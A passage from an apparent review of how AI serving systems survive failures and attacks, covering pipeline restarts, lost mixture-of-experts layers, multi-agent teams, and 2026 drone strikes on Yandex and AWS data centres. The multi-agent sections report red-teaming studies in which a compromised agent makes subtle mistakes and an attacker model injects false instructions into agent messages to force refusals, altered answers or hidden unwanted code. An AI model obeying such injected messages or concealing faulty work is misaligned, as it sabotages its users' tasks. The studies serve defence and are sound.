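*T* is the time to restart a worker, *L* is the number of layers, *p* and *d* are the times per layer for prefill and for writing one token, and the failure happens at layer *ℓ* of token *i*. With their measured values of *T* = 18.5 seconds, *L* = 32, *p* = 2.18 milliseconds and *d* = 0.85 milliseconds, the formula gives a pause of 22 seconds for a failure at the very end of a 128-token answer. They measured a pause of 64 seconds, which they call consistent with the formula. Restarting all 16 workers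 may take longer than restarting one, but if a 22-second pause is achievable, the improvement is about 55-fold rather than 160-fold.

### Carrying on without the lost experts

A service could also resume without replacing the missing experts. Sun and colleagues reject this because the system would no longer be running the intended model. Li and colleagues measured how much worse the answers would be by disabling some of DeepSeek-V3's experts, so that the router picked the next best, and testing the model on ten sets of questions. They disabled either evenly spaced experts or the ones that each test used most. The table shows the average score and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

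| Experts lost | Average, evenly spaced | Average, most used | Maths, evenly spaced | Maths, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1 in 32 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 1 in 8 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| 1 in 4 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| Half | 63.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 11.1 |

Losing one expert in 32 made almost no difference, so a service with its experts spread over 32 or more chips could reasonably carry on after one chip failed. With heavier losses, it mattered a great deal which experts were lost, much as it mattered which nodes were lost in networks with hubs. Losing half the experts at even intervals lowered the maths score by 12 points, while losing the most used half lowered it by 53. To cause the larger drop, an attacker would have to know which chips held the most used experts. Damage to one subject might not show in the average score.

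### Replicas when the system is busy

A failure removes computing capacity as well as data, and the remaining machines may not keep up with demand. In *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that deals with both problems. They ran a model with eight billion weights on machines in four US data centres, using either two or four pipelines of four machines each. Each machine copied its cache to another in the background, which increased average response time by 2.3% to 4.0%.

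When one machine fails in an ordinary system, the other three in its pipeline sit idle. KevlarFlow connects them to a machine in another pipeline that holds the same layers as the failed one. Service through the damaged pipeline resumed after about 30 seconds. Qian and colleagues compare this with ten minutes for a full restart, but they took the ten-minute figure from another study. The borrowed machine has to do the work of two, so the method depends on spare capacity.

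In their most dramatic result, users waited up to 379 times less for the first word of an answer, at two requests per second on eight machines. Two pipelines could handle that load but one couldn't, so requests piled up in the ordinary system for as long as the failure lasted. The benefit would be much smaller in a system with plenty of spare capacity.

KevlarFlow deletes the cache replicas when memory runs short and reprocesses the text if it needs them later. This is sensible for accidental failures, since GPUs in commercial services are often only 50% to 60% busy. But an attacker could flood the service with long requests until it deleted the replicas, and then crash a machine. The system would then have to reprocess the text with no spare computing power.

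*GhostServe* warns that full copies of the cache can exhaust a machine's memory and make the system less reliable. *LUMEN* (2026) describes a method that accounts for each machine's load when saving the cache and when choosing where to resume a conversation. In tests on a prototype and a simulator, this method led to faster recovery than restarting or saving the cache on a fixed plan.

### Teams of agents with a faulty member

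Some systems connect several complete models instead of splitting one. Each model acts as an agent with its own role, such as programmer or tester, and the agents send each other messages to complete a task. They may run on different companies' servers, so one of them could be badly made or malicious.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six multi-agent systems with one faulty agent each. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. They did not warn the other agents. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

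| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All discuss the work with each other | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Some work or debate together, and another has authority over them | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of the hierarchical systems to a senior agent that sees several answers to the same question. If so, the benefit may come from the extra answers rather than the hierarchy. In a linear system, later agents may see only the faulty answer.

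The comparison is not entirely fair, because the systems also differed in the number and roles of their agents. Two of the six, neither of them hierarchical, were tested only on programming, the most vulnerable task. This may exaggerate the gap between structures.

Performance fell by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in maths, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. A single wrong line can break a program, while a slightly worse translation is still usable. In a few cases, the errors improved the results, by up to 12.1% in a system where two agents debated before a judge. With GPT-4o, rewriting the agent's instructions did more damage than inserting errors (18.2% against 11.3%), apparently because the more capable model was better at hiding its mistakes. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers may not apply to current agents.

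Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector to review and correct messages. In the two systems that most needed help, one linear and one flat, this combination recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in the best case. The defense depends on the inspector, and an attacker who disabled or corrupted it could affect every message it handled.

### Altered messages

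An attacker may be able to interfere with messages between agents without controlling any agent. In He, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, the attacker could read and manipulate the messages going to one agent. The attacker knew the task but not how the agents were connected. A separate language model read the messages and wrote false instructions, which it adapted during the conversation.

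The attacker had one of three goals: to make the system refuse to answer, to change the answer to a multiple-choice question, or to add an unwanted function to a program. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over the published results for two popular software frameworks.

| Connections between agents | Refusal | Changed answer | Unwanted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 92% | 85% | 97% |
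| Tree of six | 83% | 47% | 92% |
| Three, all connected | 90% | 59% | 95% |
| Four, connected at random | 78% | 51% | 77% |

The chain was the most vulnerable for all three goals, as linear systems were in the study by Huang and colleagues. But the number of agents varied too, so the layout may not explain all of the difference. In the tree, for example, the attacker reached only one agent in six.

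Other agents often stopped the attacker from changing an answer, but rarely from adding unwanted code. He et al. suggest this is because the program still did its job with the extra function, so nothing looked wrong. Cross-checking is therefore less reliable when the attacker adds something harmful to otherwise correct work. Refusals are an unusual form of denial of service because every machine and link keeps working while users get nothing useful.

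This attack depends on poorly protected messages, and *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) reports that connections between agents often lack strict checks on who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Digital signatures, which are standard elsewhere on the internet, would let an agent reject altered messages. They wouldn't help against a faulty agent, because its incorrect messages would have valid signatures.

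### Why pipeline stages can't question each other

In a team of agents, as in a pipeline, one bad member can spoil everything that comes after it. But each agent has a whole model, so an agent that receives a program can read it, test it or write its own version. A pipeline stage has only some of the layers and receives long lists of numbers, and it has no way to check whether they are correct for the text. Engineers therefore have to add an outside check, such as the repeated calculations or statistical tests used in training.

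When agents exchange readable messages, an attacker can also make one refuse a task by sending it a plausible instruction. This doesn't work on a pipeline stage, which applies the same calculation to whatever arrives.

Some newer systems blur this distinction. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) studies attacks on agents that exchange their models' internal states instead of text. Each agent still has a whole model and can work on the problem itself, but neither it nor a human supervisor can spot a mistake just by reading the messages.

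## Case reports of attacks on data centres and AI services

In 2026 drones knocked out working data centres in Russia and the Gulf. The record of both cases consists mainly of company notices and news reports. Unlike researchers who inject faults, victims of a real attack often don't know exactly what has been broken, and they rarely publish everything they find out. These cases are still the best evidence on the sudden loss of whole sites, because no operator would destroy several of its own buildings to test for it.

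### Three Yandex data centres in four days

Yandex runs a Russian search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services, and it trains its own language models. On 8 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit its data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. They hit a second in Kaluga the next day and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. The power ratings in the table come from *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026), an article in the business daily Kommersant.

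| Site | Date | Power | Effect | AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 8 October | About 12 MW | Stopped completely | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | 9 October | 63 MW | Several modules disabled | None reported |
| Vladimir | 11 October | About 40 MW | Stopped completely | Galushkin |

News reports differ on how many of Yandex's supercomputers were at the sites the drones hit. The Associated Press (2026), in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, places two of the three at Sasovo and doesn't locate the third. Kommersant and Tom's Hardware, in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, put the third in Vladimir, so all three were at sites that were hit.

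It is less certain that the supercomputers were the intended targets. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory under Western sanctions, and the attackers may have been after the factory. But Ukraine was clearly targeting computing sites later, when it hit the AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and a data centre of the social media company VK on 18 October.

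According to the Associated Press, Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centres, but was unprepared when it lost three. CNews reports in *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026) that Yandex's website lists only five. The sixth may be a new building that the company had planned to open near its existing one in the Vladimir region.

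Yandex had lost a site before. Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* describes an accident in which an electrical substation failed for about three hours and took down the same part of Yandex's cloud that later failed at Sasovo. Yandex moved work to its other data centres. Customers who had placed their applications only in the failed part had to wait until it recovered.

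The first October strike followed a similar pattern. The loss of the Sasovo data centre caused widespread disruption, but services came back within hours, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» начал ограничивать работу своих сервисов после ударов БПЛА* (2026). Recovery took longer after the next two strikes. On the evening of 11 October, Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, answered very slowly or returned errors. Yandex's cloud business told customers that its remaining configuration was unstable and that they should use their alternative recovery plans.

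UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a report by The Bell, a Russian news outlet, in which a source familiar with Yandex's systems later explained that losing one data centre need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three can threaten core services. This explanation fits the events, but Kaluga has five times the power capacity of Sasovo, so the capacity of the lost sites changed from one day to the next as well as their number.

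Yandex coped partly by limiting its services. It switched off bulk downloads from its file storage service, Yandex Disk, to reduce the load on the servers still running. Taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message. Engineers restored payments and transfers before credit products and transaction histories.

The Associated Press reported on 22 October that most key cloud services had come back within days. Yandex, however, later dated the recovery of key cloud services to 23 October, 15 days after the first strike, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). The company also suspended its normal service guarantees for the 42 days from 8 October to 18 November. AI services on the cloud seem to have recovered sooner, as most of the tools customers use to develop AI were working again by 15 October, according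 to *После ударов по трём дата-центрам «Яндексу» помогли экстренно перенести системы* (2026).

### What happened to the supercomputers

The damage to Yandex's own AI development is much harder to establish. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov together had 2,688 Nvidia A100 GPUs, according to 2021 specifications in Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). That is about a sixth as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and the A100 is an older chip. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but would now rank about 101st.

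Outside experts initially expected heavy losses. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that it was hard to expect anything to have survived intact. The outlet T-invariant investigated and claimed that soot had entered the servers through a cooling system that draws in outside air, according to *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026).

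Yandex contradicted its critics on 26 October, announcing that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but its critics hadn't inspected the machines.

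Even on Yandex's account, the attack stopped a lot of computing. The machines were still offline on 26 October, 18 days after the strike on Sasovo. If all 2,688 GPUs there would otherwise have been working, about 1.2 million GPU-hours had been lost by then. Moving the machines and setting them up again would have added to the loss.

An undamaged supercomputer can still be put out of action if it loses power, cooling or its network connection. On 19 August 2026, a storm shut down the chilled-water cooling at a data centre used by the AI cloud company Nebius, and the halls overheated within about two hours, according to the company's *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). Servers and network switches then began to shut down. An attacker could therefore interrupt training without targeting the GPUs.

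Yandex had also put two of its three supercomputers in one building. It now plans to place all three at different sites, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *«Яндекс» разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). Separate sites would have helped if Sasovo alone had failed, but the October attackers also hit the site of the third machine.

### Which data survived

On 9 October, the day of the second strike, a representative of Russian storage developers told Kommersant's radio station that the country's data centres could lose 80% of their equipment without losing data, except for recent changes not yet copied to another site (Kommersant, *«Яндекс» разводит «облака»*, 2026).

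A month later, Yandex admitted that 2.84% of customer data in its cloud was permanently lost. It blamed severe hardware damage and the lack of backups. According to the company, customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The 80% rule described a system that copies everything to several sites, but Yandex had left many customers to arrange those copies themselves.

On Yandex Disk, the company, not the user, decided how many copies of each file to keep. It stored the copies at different sites, and the service could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Restoring access took weeks because engineers had to rebuild racks of drives and reconstruct damaged files. By 30 November, users could reach 99.99% of the data, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. These figures come from a company broadcast that Vedomosti summarised in *«Яндекс» рассказал,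 как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still switch them off. This probably took the least effort of the improvements made after the incident.

Yandex hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data or which sites had held it, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). If the 2.84% figure covers all the data in the cloud, including data at sites the drones didn't hit, the share lost at the struck sites was higher.

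### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close to one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. Nearly 60 of its services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

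AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone shouldn't affect the others. The zones in a region are close enough for customers to keep matching copies of their data in several of them without long delays.

On 3 March, AWS gave an optimistic early estimate that it would need at least a day to restore power and connectivity, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). AWS nevertheless told customers to move their work to other regions immediately, restore it from backups stored there, and redirect their users' traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

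A second AWS zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain. In the Emirates, it gave up on one of three zones and continued working on the other two. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS attributed the loss in Bahrain to damage that had spread over several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

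Customers in Bahrain had several weeks between the first and second failures to copy whatever was still accessible, while Yandex's customers had three days between the first and third strikes.

*AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes AWS's notice on the Emirates, which lists all three zones as affected. A customer with a copy in each zone could therefore still have lost service, though they were better protected against losing data than a customer who used only one zone. AWS says most customers restarted in other regions. It has promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027 but has given no date for full recovery in either country.

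The services that AWS named in March were general ones, such as storage, databases and rented servers. The case is therefore evidence about the kind of data centre that AI depends on, and only indirectly about AI.

The table compares what happened to data in the two attacks, according to the companies themselves.

| Where the customer's data was | Result |
|---|---|
| Yandex Disk, with copies at different sites | Weeks of disruption, but no file confirmed lost by 30 November |
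| Yandex Cloud, with Yandex's backup tools | No reported loss |
| Yandex Cloud as a whole | 2.84% lost, all from customers without such backups |
| AWS, only in Bahrain | Lost |
| AWS, only in the worst-hit zone in the Emirates | Lost |
| AWS, with backups in another region | Customers could restart there |

### The price of a spare site

Copies of data are cheap compared with the computers needed to use them. Suppose a company has *N* equal sites and wants to keep running at full capacity after losing any *k* of them. The remaining *N* − *k* sites must carry the whole load, so:

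*capacity needed = normal load × N/(N − k)*

A service running on five sites needs capacity for 1.25 times its normal load to survive the loss of one site, and 2.5 times to survive the loss of three. At 2.5 times, more than half the equipment is idle on an ordinary day, and few companies would pay for that much spare capacity, especially in GPUs.

However, the company may not need to run everything. If its five sites can together carry 1.25 times the normal load, any two can carry half of it. That could be enough for payments, search and taxi orders if the company drops less important functions, as Yandex did. The calculation assumes that the sites are equal and can all do the same work, which was clearly not true of Yandex's. But it suggests that a company with a good plan for reducing its services can survive a much larger attack than the one it bought spare equipment for.

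Yandex also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which normally takes months, and arranged for customers to move to three rival clouds, Selectel, K2 Cloud and VK Cloud. About nine days after the companies made this arrangement, a drone hit a VK data centre. VK reported that its services stayed available, but the strike showed that the same attacker could reach one of the fallback clouds.

Placing data centres farther apart also slows communication between them. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* advertised the planned zone near Vladimir as less than a millisecond from its neighbour. Such a short delay suits banks, which want two copies of an account to match before they confirm a payment. If a local fire or a failed switch disables one of two buildings that close together, the other can take over, but a drone that can reach one can reach both. Spreading sites more widely across Russia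 may not have been enough to protect them either, since the October strikes hit five regions in 11 days.

On 2 November President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring commercial data centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for a list of approved online services to use during attacks or internet shutdowns. Kommersant puts the total capacity of Russian data centres at about 1.8 gigawatts. A tenth of that would be 180 megawatts, more than the 115 megawatts of the three Yandex sites combined. The real reserve will be smaller, because the total includes corporate and government sites that the decree doesn't cover. The reserve may also lack suitable chips. Spare computing capacity doesn't preserve data either, as a technology expert explained in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026).

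Replacing chips is the main obstacle to restoring AI systems after an attack. One of Kommersant's industry sources estimated that replacement hardware could take up to six months to arrive. Sanctions make Nvidia's chips especially hard for Yandex to buy. A company can easily keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so an attack on a training cluster needn't destroy the model, but it can leave the owner with nowhere to continue training it.

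The sensible response for most companies is probably to keep checkpoints at distant sites and accept that training may stop for a while. Unlike a payment service, a training run can be interrupted for six months, though its owner may fall behind competitors. A company that already owns several clusters could instead spread one run over them and let the surviving sites continue, as Decoupled DiLoCo does in simulations.

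Neither attack tested that idea. Yandex describes its supercomputers as separate clusters, and there is no public record of either attack hitting a single training run spread over several sites. A run spread over Yandex's three supercomputers would have stopped anyway, because all three were offline at once.

### Copies abroad

Storing a copy of the data in another country is the obvious defence against an attacker who can reach every site in the home country. According to the Associated Press, Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. AWS's customers did something similar by restarting in other regions.

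Russian companies have less freedom to do this, because the government requires them to store data inside the country. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that this requirement makes the infrastructure easier to take down. Data-sovereignty rules can also limit companies elsewhere. Kevin Miller, an executive at the software company IFS, told TechTarget that they make it harder to move data out of a damaged region quickly and legally.

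The October strikes may lead Russia to loosen its rules. Businesses were already talking to the government about data centres in "friendly" countries, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Industry sources cited by TechRadar say some companies have started moving operations abroad, but they do not name the companies or give amounts of data.

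Governments have reasons for wanting data kept in the country, such as keeping it under their own courts and out of reach of foreign ones. But they could require only one copy to stay in the country and allow an encrypted backup abroad, which would give up some control in exchange for protection against this kind of attack. The backup wouldn't keep services running unless the owner had also arranged for computers abroad to run them.

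### Floods of traffic

Attackers can interrupt an AI service without damaging anything. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines send requests at once until genuine users can't get through. OpenAI attributed periodic ChatGPT outages in November 2023 to abnormal traffic that resembled such an attack. On 27 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it was temporarily limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services, though existing users could still log in.

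DeepSeek did not state the type of attack or the amount of traffic in its notice. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so many real people were also trying to register. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of DeepSeek's trouble came from hostile traffic. The organisers of the Agora run had the same difficulty with their requests to join, even though they had more information.

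In either case, the operator has to turn some requests away before they use up GPU time. Closing registration is a simple way to do this, and it protects people who already have accounts. But it also keeps new users out, which is part of what the attacker wanted, and it doesn't stop an attacker who already has accounts.

A flood of traffic does far less lasting harm than a drone strike because nothing has to be rebuilt once the flood stops. Extra data centres can absorb some of the traffic, but only if the flood doesn't overwhelm something they all share, such as the login service.
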